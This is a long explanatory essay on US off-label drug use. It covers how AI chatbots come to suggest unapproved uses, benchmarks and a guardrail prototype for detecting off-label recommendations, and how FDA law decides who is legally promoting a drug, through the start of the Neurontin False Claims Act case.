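# Who Is Promoting a Drug When an AI Recommends an Off-Label Use

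## Off-label drug use and the parties behind an AI answer

Off-label use means using an approved drug for a condition, patient group, dose or route of administration that its label does not cover. It is legal and common in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which drugs may go on sale, mostly leaves doctors free to prescribe drugs off-label. It is much stricter with the companies that sell the drugs, which risk prosecution if they promote an unapproved use of their own products.

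The rules behind that difference developed when information about drugs came mainly from doctors and drug companies. Chatbots and clinical software built on large language models (programs that generate text from patterns in large collections of writing) now also mention off-label uses to clinicians and patients. Often no drug company is involved in the answer. Whether anyone is promoting the drug in those cases, and who, depends partly on how several companies divide the work of producing one answer.

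### What FDA approves

A company that wants to sell a new drug must show FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients, explains that a safe drug can still have side effects, but the benefits of a particular use have to outweigh its risks. A risk that is acceptable when treating cancer may therefore be unacceptable when treating hay fever.

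The statutory test for effectiveness is "substantial evidence", which FDA restated in a Federal Register notice (2026). The company needs adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. One such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. Each use must meet the test separately because evidence for one use "provides no guarantee of the effectiveness or safety of additional uses", according to FDA's guidance for drug and device companies, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025).

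The label is the document that comes out of this process, and it is much longer than the sticker on a pharmacy bottle. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress, lists its required parts, including the approved uses, dosage, contraindications (situations in which the risk outweighs any benefit), warnings, adverse reactions and clinical studies. In the legal sense, "labeling" also covers other material that accompanies or explains the drug, including promotional material. Congress outlawed false labels in 1906, began requiring proof of safety in 1938 and added proof of effectiveness only in 1962.

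Doctors can prescribe a drug off-label in several ways. The most obvious is to use it for a different disease, as when an oncologist gives a drug approved for one cancer to a patient with another. FDA also counts prescribing two tablets a day when the approved dose is one, or an oral solution when the approved form is a capsule. Bodie adds giving children a drug approved only for adults, and long-term use of a drug that its maker tested for only eight weeks.

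Labels also fall behind medicine. Adding a use normally takes a supplemental application with supporting data, and the company decides whether to file one. Once the brand has left the market and only cheap generics remain, there may be no company with a commercial reason to file. FDA describes some ways around this in the Federal Register notice. A program for older cancer drugs has updated three labels so far. A 2021 law lets the agency require changes to certain generic labels, for instance when doctors have already accepted a use that the label omits. FDA also recently approved leucovorin, an old drug, for a rare genetic disorder of folate transport based on published literature that included individual case reports. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label whether a use is missing because the evidence is poor or only because nobody applied.

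### Why doctors may go outside the label

FDA regulates drugs and their makers, while the states license and discipline doctors. As Bodie explains, the federal drug statute gives FDA no authority over the practice of medicine, so a licensed physician may generally prescribe an approved drug for a use FDA never reviewed. Courts have long accepted this. The Supreme Court called off-label use "accepted and necessary" in *Buckman* (2001), a case about orthopedic bone screws, as quoted by Bexis (2021) on a drug and device law blog.

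During the COVID-19 pandemic, FDA posted messages telling the public to stop taking ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for the virus. Three doctors who had prescribed it sued. In *Apter v. Department of Health & Human Services*, Judge Willett (2023) wrote for a federal appeals court that "FDA is not a physician". The court said the agency could share information but had pointed to no authority for giving medical advice. The ruling only allowed the suit to go ahead, and it did not depend on whether ivermectin works against COVID-19.

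The drug statute expressly protects practitioners' prescribing from interference, but the protection covers "any legally marketed device", and the trial court in *Apter* read it as not applying to doctors prescribing drugs. Doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs off-label therefore seems to rest mainly on the fact that Congress did not give FDA the power to restrict it.

Off-label prescribing has limits. FDA lists the Controlled Substances Act and state licensing and practice rules among the laws that can restrict even an approved drug, and Bodie notes that FDA can set special conditions for prescribing risky drugs.

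### How common it is, and how it turns out

About one in four outpatient prescriptions is off-label, according to the newest national estimate. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, compared about 1.6 million prescriptions from a federal household survey, covering 2016 to 2021, with a database of approved uses. They counted a prescription as on-label if the drug was approved for any condition on record for the patient, which put the off-label share at 25%. The share was about 44% when they required the drug to be approved for the specific condition that the survey linked to the prescription.

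This figure is therefore uncertain. The survey relies on what people report, so a patient who doesn't disclose bipolar disorder can make an on-label prescription look off-label. The method also matches drugs to diseases without considering dose, which leads it to undercount off-label use. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite earlier estimates ranging from 11% in Quebec to 38% in the United States. Off-label use is even more common among hospitalized children. In *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2024) pooled 45 studies from around the world and estimated that 56% of prescriptions were off-label or unlicensed. One reason, according to *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, is that researchers have historically kept children out of trials over safety concerns.

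Off-label prescribing is standard in cancer care. Bodie describes a 2018 comparison of 43 cancer drugs with a reference list that Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, uses when deciding what to cover. Of the 451 accepted uses listed for those drugs, 56% were off-label, and the researchers rated 91% of the off-label uses as well accepted. These percentages describe listed uses, not prescriptions. An older analysis of insurance data, which Blankart and Lichtenberg cite, found that 41% of cancer prescriptions were off-label. An oncologist who prescribed only for labeled uses would have to give up many treatments that the field accepts.

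Dementia care shows how off-label prescribing can harm patients. The FDA approved antipsychotics such as risperidone, olanzapine and quetiapine for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but doctors have also widely prescribed them off-label for the behavioral symptoms of dementia. Blankart and Lichtenberg note that certain antipsychotics increase these patients' risk of death and worsen their cognition. This is close to what Bodie calls the worst case, in which a use becomes routine before anyone has done the research that would have shown it to be harmful.

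Most off-label prescribing probably falls between these two. Bodie cites a 2006 study of office-based doctors in which 27% of off-label prescriptions had strong scientific support. If that figure is still roughly right, widespread off-label use of a drug is weak evidence that it works for that use. This matters for any software that learns about drugs from what people have written about them.

### The same sentence from a doctor and from a seller

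A neurologist who tells a patient that "this epilepsy drug often helps people with migraine" is practicing medicine. If a sales representative for the drug's maker tells the neurologist the same thing, the company may have broken the law, even though the statement is equally true.

The difference arises because federal law forbids a company to distribute a drug for an intended use that FDA has not approved, and the company's own statements are evidence of what it intends. Selling a drug on those terms may count as "misbranding", a federal offense. The sentence matters legally as evidence of the product's intended use, so its legal effect depends on whose product it is and who is speaking for the seller.

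In its guidance, FDA defines a "firm" as those legally responsible for a product's labeling, such as manufacturers, distributors and their licensees, together with "any persons communicating on behalf of these entities". The guidance is not binding, and the definition applies only to that document. The last phrase is the most relevant to AI companies, because they seldom make or distribute drugs, but some may well be communicating for a company that does.

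FDA defends this asymmetry mostly on the basis of incentives. If a company could sell its epilepsy drug for migraine based on the epilepsy approval, it would have little reason to pay for migraine trials, and patients might take an ineffective drug instead of trying a better one. In *The Law, Economics, and Medicine of Off-Label Prescribing*, Comanor and Needleman (2016) see a "major dissonance" in the result, because doctors may prescribe for unapproved uses and are encouraged to read about them, but cannot get the information from the drug's supplier, one of its likeliest sources.

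Both arguments are about a speaker who has a drug to sell and probably knows more about it than anyone else. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot normally has no drug to sell and no private trial data, so neither argument applies to it without further reasoning.

### Four parties to one answer

Four kinds of company or institution can have a role in an AI answer about a drug. The drug company holds the approval for the drug, or makes or distributes it. The model developer trains the AI model. The vendor sells or offers a finished product, often built on another company's model. The deployer is the hospital, clinic, telehealth company or public body that makes the product available to clinicians or patients.

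Suppose a hospital doctor types a question about a patient. The hospital's system passes it to the vendor's product, perhaps with details from the patient's chart. The vendor's software adds instructions, and possibly passages from medical references, and sends it all to the developer's model, which generates a reply. The vendor's software may filter the reply or add a warning before it appears on the hospital's screen.

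An off-label use can be added to the answer or removed from it at almost any of these steps. The developer can train the model to be cautious about drugs, the vendor can restrict its sources to approved labels, and the hospital can turn off treatment suggestions. The drug company may have contributed only the label and some published trials, or it may have paid for the space next to the answer.

An experiment by a researcher at Amazon shows that the company that develops a model can be separate from the party that sets it up to answer customers. In *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, Lopez-Martinez (2024) set up Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced, as a shopping assistant. Simulated customers supplied a picture of a drug's label and asked a question about it. An automated check flagged off-label recommendations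 in 15.4% of 14,300 replies. This figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use, because every question paired a drug with a known off-label use of it.

One company trained the model and a researcher at another designed the shop, while the makers of the 35 drugs had no role in either. Lopez-Martinez nonetheless calls the flagged replies "off-label promotion", which is a fair description in everyday English. Legally, though, promotion means communication by or for a company that encourages the use of its drug, and it is hard to say which company that would be here.

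In *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*, attorneys at the law firm Mintz drew an early distinction between a chatbot's developer and a company that builds the chatbot into its own product, such as a search engine, because either might advertise its product as a source of medical advice.

### One drug in five settings

An invented drug, Cestramide, makes these arrangements easier to compare. The FDA approved it for epileptic seizures in adults, and its label does not mention migraine. Two small published trials suggest that it reduces the number of migraine attacks, a third found no effect, and the maker has never applied to add migraine to the label. The example is realistic, since Pharmacy Times (2004) gave epilepsy drugs for headaches as an example of off-label use.

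The question is always about an adult with frequent migraines who has tried two approved preventive drugs without success. The answer is always that Cestramide, an epilepsy drug, may reduce the number of attacks. A doctor who agreed could lawfully prescribe it. Only the setting changes:

- The maker of Cestramide runs a chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its products, and a doctor asks there.
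- A doctor asks a free medical search tool that lives on advertising. The maker of Cestramide buys ads that run beside answers on neurology. Its contract gives it no say over the answers.
- A patient asks a general chatbot, the sort people also use for recipes and tax questions. Its owner has no dealings with the maker.
- A patient asks the assistant on a telehealth company's website. The company arranges an online consultation with a doctor and then sells the patient the drug.
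- A hospital's record system shows the suggestion to a neurologist who has the patient's chart open. The hospital earns nothing extra if she picks Cestramide.

A single changed fact, such as a payment from the maker to the company behind the record system, would make a different case. As they stand, the settings divide the four roles like this:

| Setting | Drug company | Model developer | Vendor | Deployer |
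|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company's chatbot | Runs the chatbot | Outside AI company | Software firm hired by the drug company | None; the drug company fills this role |
| Ad-funded tool for doctors | Buys ads beside the answers | Outside AI company | Owner of the tool | None; doctors sign up directly |
| General chatbot | No part | Owner of the chatbot | Same company | None; patients sign up directly |
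| Telehealth company | Makes the drug; no part in the assistant | Outside AI company | Software firm | Telehealth company, which also sells the drug |
| Hospital record system | No part | Outside AI company | Maker of the record system | Hospital |

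## How AI systems come to suggest unapproved uses

In all five settings, Cestramide can appear in an answer about migraine without anyone deciding to recommend an unapproved use. Much of the text language models learn from discusses whether a drug works but not whether FDA has approved the use. Searching the medical literature before answering doesn't necessarily fix this, because journals and treatment guidelines discuss off-label uses freely.

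### From a trial report to an answer

In training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Suppose the training text includes the two favorable Cestramide trials, a review article that cites them and some forum posts by patients. All of these link Cestramide to migraine, but few are likely to mention that the maker never applied for approval for that use. The model learns the link whether or not they mention it. Lopez-Martinez suggests that social media and journal articles may be the largest source of data on off-label use.

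The training text may also include Cestramide's label, but the label omits migraine rather than listing it as an unapproved use. The model would have to infer the approval status from that omission, while several other documents explicitly link the drug to migraine.

Many medical AI products also search for passages to add to the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A search for migraine treatments will probably find the Cestramide trials. Unless the vendor has programmed the product to fetch the label of every drug it is about to mention, the search will probably miss Cestramide's label, which would show whether the use is approved but doesn't contain the word "migraine".

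The model then writes its reply. Even when advertisers have no influence, nothing in this step requires the model to check the suggested use against the drug's label. The reply may include a statement that the use is off-label because similar texts in the training data often did, or because the vendor instructed the model to include one, but the model can produce a fluent answer without it.

Safety information is also often left out of writing about drugs. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, sampled three approved uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs. Wikipedia's articles on the drugs named 20% of the approved uses but 10% of the contraindications, and the gap was slightly wider in abstracts of medical papers. FDA labels named both about equally often. Developers rarely publish their training text, so the study can't show that this imbalance causes models' errors.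 The imbalance does make it likely that a model was trained on more text about what a drug is good for than about who should avoid it.

### Tests of whether models can tell the difference

In the most direct test, reported in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models a drug and a disease and asked them to choose between "indication", "contraindication" and "off-label use". The correct answers came from PrimeKG, a public database that sorts pairs of drugs and diseases into these categories. The test is now historical, since the models were already old. The GPT-4 version, for example, dates from June 2023.

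This is how four of them classified uses that PrimeKG lists as off-label:

| Model | "Indication" | "Contraindication" | "Off-label use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 4% | 5% | 91% |

Llama 2's high score is misleading because the model also classified every approved use as off-label. GPT-4 did much better on the other categories, correctly classifying 78% of approved uses and 65% of contraindications. Its main weakness was classifying off-label uses as approved. When Zhao and colleagues added "unknown" as a fourth choice, GPT-4 identified only 2% of the off-label uses and still classified 71% of them as approved uses. They also report 91% accuracy for GPT-4 on an easier test that excluded off-label uses.

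Some of this confusion may come from the wording, because doctors often use "indication" for any good medical reason to give a drug, whether or not FDA has approved that use. But the models could choose "off-label use" as a separate answer, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Rayeed and colleagues ran a newer test on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all small models that anyone can download. Each model had to pick the right disease for a drug from five options, so guessing would score 20%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 32% to 50% on approved uses and from 29% to 36% on off-label uses. On contraindications, accuracy never got above 27%. The wrong options were diseases with no link to the drug, so a model could answer an off-label question correctly without any information about approval.

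PrimeKG, the answer key for both tests, contains errors. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) compared it with prescribing in 183,950 hospital admissions. Prescribing generally supported the approved uses, but doctors didn't, overall, avoid the drugs it lists as contraindicated. For example, PrimeKG wrongly lists fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a clotting disorder for which it is a standard treatment. The contraindication scores are therefore less reliable than the others.

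Neither test included the leading models of late 2026, so the results don't show whether those models share GPT-4's confusion. Other 2026 studies cover newer models but address somewhat different questions. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff on a set of questions about drug labels, which they put to models with and without the label. They found substantial gaps in the models' ability to stick to the facts, find information in long documents and decline questions they should not answer. Evidently, a model that is given the label may still use it incorrectly.

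Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, looked at what models recommend in mental health care, where doctors often disagree about treatment. They wrote 19 cases in three versions, as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Many models gave clinicians something like a specialist's consultation and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. When the question asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, models more often suggested, usually with conditions, options that they rated below zero in a separate exercise. The study has no answer key, so these are not error rates. Still, a patient who asks "are there any meds you'd recommend?" may get a weaker suggestion than one who asks what to do.

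### A filter for off-label recommendations

If a model doesn't reliably track approval status, a vendor can check its replies before anyone sees them. Lopez-Martinez built a prototype of such a guardrail for the shopping assistant in his experiment. It works in four steps:

1. A program corrects the spelling in the customer's question.
2. Two small language models scan the reply, one for names of drugs and the other for names of diseases.
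3. The software matches these names to entries in FDALabel, FDA's database of more than 147,000 product labels. It converts each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the entry whose numbers point in the most similar direction.
4. For each drug in the customer's question, the software retrieves the approved uses. If the reply mentions a disease that isn't among them, another language model judges whether the reply recommends the drug for that disease. If so, the guardrail flags the reply as off-label promotion.

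Without the last judgment, the guardrail would flag warnings along with recommendations, because "this drug is not approved for insomnia" and "this drug can help with insomnia" refer to the same drug and disease.

For the demonstration, Lopez-Martinez combined 100 question templates with 143 known off-label uses of 35 drugs. The guardrail flagged 15.4% of the assistant's replies as recommending an off-label use, with at least one flag for 33 of the drugs. People checked a random sample of 2,000 replies and found that about 86% of the flags were correct and that the guardrail caught about 80% of the off-label recommendations. If those rates held for every reply, the assistant recommended an off-label use in roughly 16% of them, even though it had the drug's label each time.

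The guardrail would probably miss Cestramide in all five settings. It looks up only the drugs named in the question, and the migraine question contains none. A vendor could fix this by also looking up the drugs named in the reply.

Matching diseases is harder. When Rayeed and colleagues searched whole FDA labels for the exact or alternative names of diseases, they found only 24% of the approved uses that PrimeKG lists for those drugs. Such misses can happen when a database names a subtype and the label names the broader disease. Comparing meanings instead of exact words should catch more matches, but it can also miss differences that matter to FDA. For example, donepezil is approved for dementia of the Alzheimer's type, so the guardrail has to recognize vascular dementia as a different, unapproved use.

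Lopez-Martinez also notes that the guardrail ignores age, sex, dose and contraindications. It would let a wrong dose through if the drug was approved for the patient's disease, even though a wrong dose can make the use off-label. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a small test of dosing advice for long-acting antipsychotic injections, in which ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, 95%.

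More fundamentally, the guardrail has no information about how strong the evidence for a use is. It flagged uses such as prazosin for nightmares in post-traumatic stress disorder, quetiapine for insomnia and sildenafil for low blood oxygen at high altitude, and it would treat a dangerous use the same way. Lopez-Martinez writes that promoting a product for an unapproved use is "unsafe and illegal", but whether a use is safe depends on the drug, the patient and the evidence. Blocking every flagged reply would also block replies that suggest standard cancer treatments.

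A better filter would need at least one category between "approved" and "unacceptable", and older models have done poorly with that kind of category. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge treatments in 500 invented lung cancer cases. In 60 cases, the drug suited the tumor, but an oncologist needed to review it first, for instance because the patient was very frail. Across eight setups, the models misclassified 83% to 100% of these cases. The best-scoring setup overall misclassified all 60, calling 31 fully supported and 29 unsupported. A filter that allowed well-supported off-label uses would need similar judgment, although needing an oncologist's review isn't the same as being off-label.

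### Measuring harm instead

Another approach is to ignore approval status and ask whether the advice could hurt someone. The largest such test discussed here is NOHARM, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised in 2026). It started with 100 cases adapted from real written requests in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties, from allergy to pulmonology. Doctors chose ten ways to vary the details of each case without changing the right advice, which brought the total to 1,100 cases.

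A panel of 29 board-certified physicians rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians scored each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms. A model made an error if it recommended an action with a low score or left out one with a high score. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe. Another AI system compared the models' answers with these ratings and agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

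The main results cover 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical references. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases involved an error with the potential for severe harm. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the answers exactly, and Wu and colleagues caution against reading them as rates of actual injury.

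More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. The raters judged medical benefit and harm, not FDA approval, so a model would be making an error if it left out an off-label drug they had scored as clearly appropriate. A vendor that blocked all off-label suggestions could therefore make its product look safer to a regulator while making it worse for some patients. NOHARM can't show how often models leave out appropriate off-label drugs, because it doesn't report results by approval status and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up.

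Some other benchmarks reward off-label answers without distinguishing them from approved ones. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the drug, dose and route that appear in real hospital prescriptions, so if the doctor prescribed off-label, the off-label choice counts as correct.

### Off-label and inaccurate are separate questions

An AI's answer can stay within a drug's approved use and still be wrong for the patient. FDA has approved imatinib for a form of leukemia, but the drug doesn't work against cancers with a mutation called T315I. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) gives this example when introducing a collection of 1,464 cases in which experts have recorded that a genetic change makes a cancer resistant to a drug.

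In a similar NOHARM case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer. Because FDA has approved nivolumab for advanced melanoma, a filter that checked only whether the drug was approved for the disease would have passed both answers.

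An off-label answer can likewise be sound, as it often is in cancer care. The Cestramide answer is partly sound. Two small trials support the statement that the drug "may reduce the number of attacks", but the answer leaves out a third trial that found no effect. Mentioning that trial would make the answer more accurate, and adding that FDA hasn't approved the drug for migraine would make it more candid, but the use would still be off-label.

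## How US law turns words about a drug into unlawful promotion

The Cestramide answer is off-label in all five settings, but that alone doesn't mean anyone broke the law. As Klasmeier points out in *FDA, Medical Communications, and Intended Use* (2023), the main US drug statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, does not expressly prohibit "off-label promotion." The government has to prove the offense through more general rules about labeling and shipping drugs. Klasmeier, who represented drug and device companies when she wrote the article, disagrees with FDA about how far those rules reach, but the two sides mostly agree on how the rules fit together.

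### From a claim to an offense

Suppose a sales representative for the maker of Cestramide tells a neurologist that the drug works for migraine, and the company goes on shipping it. The usual case against the company has four links:

1. The claim shows a new intended use. Under an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 201.128, a company's statements about its drug are evidence of what the company intends the drug for, which now seems to include migraine.
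2. The label lacks directions for that use. Under 21 U.S.C. 352(f)(1), labeling must contain "adequate directions for use", and FDA takes "use" to mean every intended use. Cestramide's label covers only seizures.
3. Without those directions, the drug is misbranded.
4. Shipping the drug is the offense. Section 331(a) of the U.S. Code's title on food and drugs prohibits introducing a misbranded drug into interstate commerce. The prohibition extends to "the causing thereof", so a person who never handles the drug can commit the offense by causing someone else to ship it.

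This theory treats shipping the drug as the crime and the representative's statement as evidence. Whether this reasoning survives a free-speech challenge is contested.

The "intent" in "intended use" refers to the purpose for which a company sells its drug, and the government doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A first offense is a misdemeanor unless the company intended to defraud or mislead, which makes it a felony.

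### Why the company can't simply add directions

The obvious remedy would be for the company to print directions for migraine on the label. The rules for prescription drugs prevent this.

*Drugs; adequate directions for use* (21 CFR 201.5, in the eCFR) defines adequate directions as those under which "the layman can use a drug safely". No wording could meet that test for a drug that is safe only under a doctor's supervision, so prescription drugs rely on exemptions. Section 352(f)(1) itself, as published on GovInfo, requires the health secretary to exempt drugs when such directions aren't necessary to protect public health.

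The main exemption for prescription drugs, 21 CFR 201.100, replaces directions for laypeople with information for licensed practitioners. That information must cover the purposes for which the company advertises the drug. A related exemption for new drugs, in the eCFR's *New drugs or new animal drugs*, applies only to the extent that the company claimed the exemption in an approved application. FDA approved Cestramide for seizures, so the exemption doesn't extend to migraine. The company can stop making the migraine claim, or run the trials and apply to add the use.

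It is less certain whether "use" means only the disease or also details such as the dose. The directions listed in section 201.5 include the dose, frequency, duration and route as well as the condition, so on a broad reading, a company that recommends a higher dose of Cestramide for seizures has created a new intended use. Klasmeier describes a narrower reading, under which the label needs directions for each disease and the company may accurately promote an unlabeled dose. She writes that courts have not resolved the point. An AI answer about an unapproved dose for an approved disease is therefore a harder case than the migraine answer.

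### Whose intent counts

Section 201.128 is about the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling", or their representatives. The Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), which amended the regulation, explains how FDA reads this phrase. As in FDA's guidance, "firms" covers manufacturers, packers, distributors and their representatives.

That group doesn't include a neurologist who prescribes Cestramide for migraine or a medical journal that publishes a favorable trial. It does include an outside company that speaks as the drug company's representative. The regulation doesn't define "representative", so it is arguable whether a software firm that builds or runs a chatbot for a drug company counts as one.

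A seller further down the supply chain can also have its own intent. Under the last sentence of section 201.128, a packer, distributor or seller who intends a drug for different uses than its supplier did must provide labeling for those uses. A telehealth company that sells Cestramide for migraine could therefore create a new intended use even if the manufacturer has mentioned only seizures. Section 331(c) separately prohibits receiving a misbranded drug in interstate commerce and delivering it for pay.

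"Objective" means that a court looks at the evidence instead of accepting the seller's account. In *United States v. Carlson*, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts, with labels saying the products were not for human consumption. The trial judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable person would conclude the manufacturer, seller or dispenser intended. The jury convicted all the defendants.

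Sellers can show their intent without making any claim. *United States v. Travia* involved people accused of selling balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in the parking lot of a rock concert. The court reasoned that buyers and sellers both understood what the gas was for, so the absence of labels might strengthen the government's case.

FDA relies on cases like these to reject the view, common among drug companies, that only promotional claims are evidence of intended use. Under that rule, a seller could escape regulation by keeping quiet or printing a false disclaimer. FDA also cites a case that shows the danger, in which a man sold the active ingredient of a cough suppressant for recreational use and five customers died during the four months his company operated. But none of these defendants was supplying doctors with an approved drug. The cases show that silence does not protect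 someone running a disguised drug business, but they give much less guidance on what the maker of an approved drug may know or say.

### Why knowledge alone is not enough

Until 2021, if a company knew that people would use its drug for a purpose it wasn't offering the drug for, the last sentence of section 201.128 required it to provide adequate labeling for that use. Manufacturers worried that they could be responsible for off-label use merely because they knew about it, as FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* describes. Taken literally, the sentence was impossible for many companies to comply with, since they know that doctors prescribe off-label and can't add a use to the label without FDA's approval.

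FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015. Its 2017 final rule instead tied the duty to "the totality of the evidence", which industry groups attacked as a new and unsupported standard. That version never took effect. FDA proposed another text in 2020, and the current one took effect on September 1, 2021.

The amendment removed the old sentence and added that a firm is not treated as intending an unapproved use of an approved drug "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing it that way. FDA reasoned that providers prescribe off-label on their own judgment about individual patients. It also confirmed that such knowledge does not automatically require the firm to provide labeling for the use.

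Other edits broadened the regulation, or at least made its breadth more visible. The law firm King & Spalding compared the old and new texts and found that intent was once "determined by" a company's expressions or shown by the circumstances of distribution. Now expressions are one of several things that "may" show intent, along with the product's "design or composition." FDA maintains that the amendment only describes its existing practice.

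The word "solely" in the new limit means that a company's knowledge of an off-label use can still count in combination with other evidence. One commenter asked FDA to delete the word for that reason, and FDA refused because it intended that meaning. Suppose sales data show that half of all Cestramide goes to migraine patients. The data alone wouldn't establish a new intended use, but they might help to do so if the company had also set its sales targets by the number of migraine patients in each district.

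FDA's own examples help to locate the line, although the agency stresses that each depends on its facts:

- A company sends doctors extra safety warnings to reduce the risk to patients who take its drug off-label. FDA would not treat this as relevant to intended use.
- A company discusses an approved use with a doctor whose patients all fall outside the approved population. This doesn't establish a new intended use by itself, but it may count together with other evidence.
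- A company makes a stent in a size that suits a different use from the stated one. The design may be evidence of the different use, even if nobody has promoted it.

The amendment's limit concerns knowledge of what health care providers do, and a chatbot is not a health care provider. If the maker of Cestramide learned that chatbots were suggesting its drug for migraine, the wording wouldn't strictly cover that knowledge. But the same reasoning should probably apply, since a patient still needs a prescription and the company has said and done nothing to encourage the use.

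### Labeling that never touches the drug

The government can also treat the words themselves as part of the drug's labeling. Under the statute, labeling covers written, printed or graphic matter on a product or its packaging, or "accompanying" the product.

The leading case is *Kordel v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1948. Lelord Kordel sold health products made of vitamins, minerals and herbs, and supplied retailers with pamphlets about them. He sent some of the pamphlets separately from the products and at different times. The Court held that the pamphlets still accompanied the products because their text was connected to the products, and the two didn't have to travel together. As Klasmeier summarizes the test, the material has to supplement or explain the product in connection with its distribution and sale.

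FDA's regulations give a long list of examples of labeling, including brochures, calendars, price lists, film strips and sound recordings. Text on a screen could reasonably be added to it. It is harder for an AI answer to meet the requirement of a connection with the drug's distribution and sale. In a 1964 case about bottled vinegar and honey, which Klasmeier quotes, a federal appeals court warned that labeling does not include "every writing which bears some relation to the product". An explanation of Cestramide on the website of a company that sells it seems much closer to Kordel's pamphlets than the same explanation from a general chatbot whose owner has no part in selling the drug.

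If an answer does count as labeling, the drug may be misbranded on the first ground in the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, section 352(a), which is that the labeling is false or misleading. According to Klasmeier, FDA doesn't typically use this ground against claims about what a drug can treat, because the agency would have to wait for a company to make the claim and then prove in court that the claim was false or misleading.

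FDA has an easier argument that applies even when everything said about the drug is true. Whether a product is a "new drug" that needs approval depends on the uses "prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling". A brochure that recommends Cestramide for migraine can therefore turn this approved epilepsy drug into an unapproved new drug for migraine. Section 331(d) prohibits shipping it for that use.

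### The advertising rule

A separate rule for advertising, section 352(n), applies only to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor. A prescription drug is misbranded unless that party's advertisements include, among other information, a brief summary of the drug's side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. FDA's advertising regulations also prohibit advertisements for an approved drug from recommending or suggesting a use outside its approved labeling.

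The rule covers advertisements that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or "causes" someone else to issue. A drug company is still responsible for an advertisement if it hires an agency to write it or a website to display it. But the website's owner doesn't become a manufacturer, packer or distributor by selling the space. If the maker of Cestramide buys an advertisement beside an AI answer about migraine, the rule clearly covers the advertisement. To apply the rule to the answer too, the government would need evidence that the maker issued the answer or caused the vendor to issue it, for instance by paying for a mention of the drug.

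### How off-label promotion became a payment case

The largest sums in off-label cases have often come from a different statute, the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or causes someone else to submit one. It also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and share in what they recover. The first case to apply this law to off-label promotion, *Franklin v. Parke-Davis*, involved an epilepsy drug allegedly promoted for migraine and other conditions.

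FDA approved Neurontin (gabapentin) in December 1993 for epilepsy, but only as an add-on for patients whose seizures another drug had not fully controlled. Executives at Warner-Lambert, which owned the drug's maker Parke-Davis, considered that market too small. The company decided to promote Neurontin for migraine, bipolar disorder, attention deficit disorder and other conditions, with little or no evidence that it worked for them.

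Parke-Davis hired David Franklin, a microbiologist, as a medical liaison in the spring of 1996, but he came to believe that his real job was illegal marketing. He alleged that marketing firms produced articles about new uses of the drug and that the company paid doctors to sign them as authors. He also alleged that the company paid doctors with cash, expensive meals and stays at luxury resorts, which would raise a separate question about kickbacks. He left after four months and sued that August.

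The legal theory was new. Parke-Davis had not sent the government any bills for Neurontin, so Franklin had to connect its marketing to bills that other people sent. His argument went as follows:

1. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for a drug only if the use is approved or otherwise medically accepted, for example because an official reference list supports it.
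2. Many of the uses that Parke-Davis promoted were neither.
3. The promotion led doctors to prescribe Neurontin for those uses, and Medicaid received claims for the prescriptions.
4. Those claims were false because Medicaid should not have paid them, and Parke-Davis had caused them.

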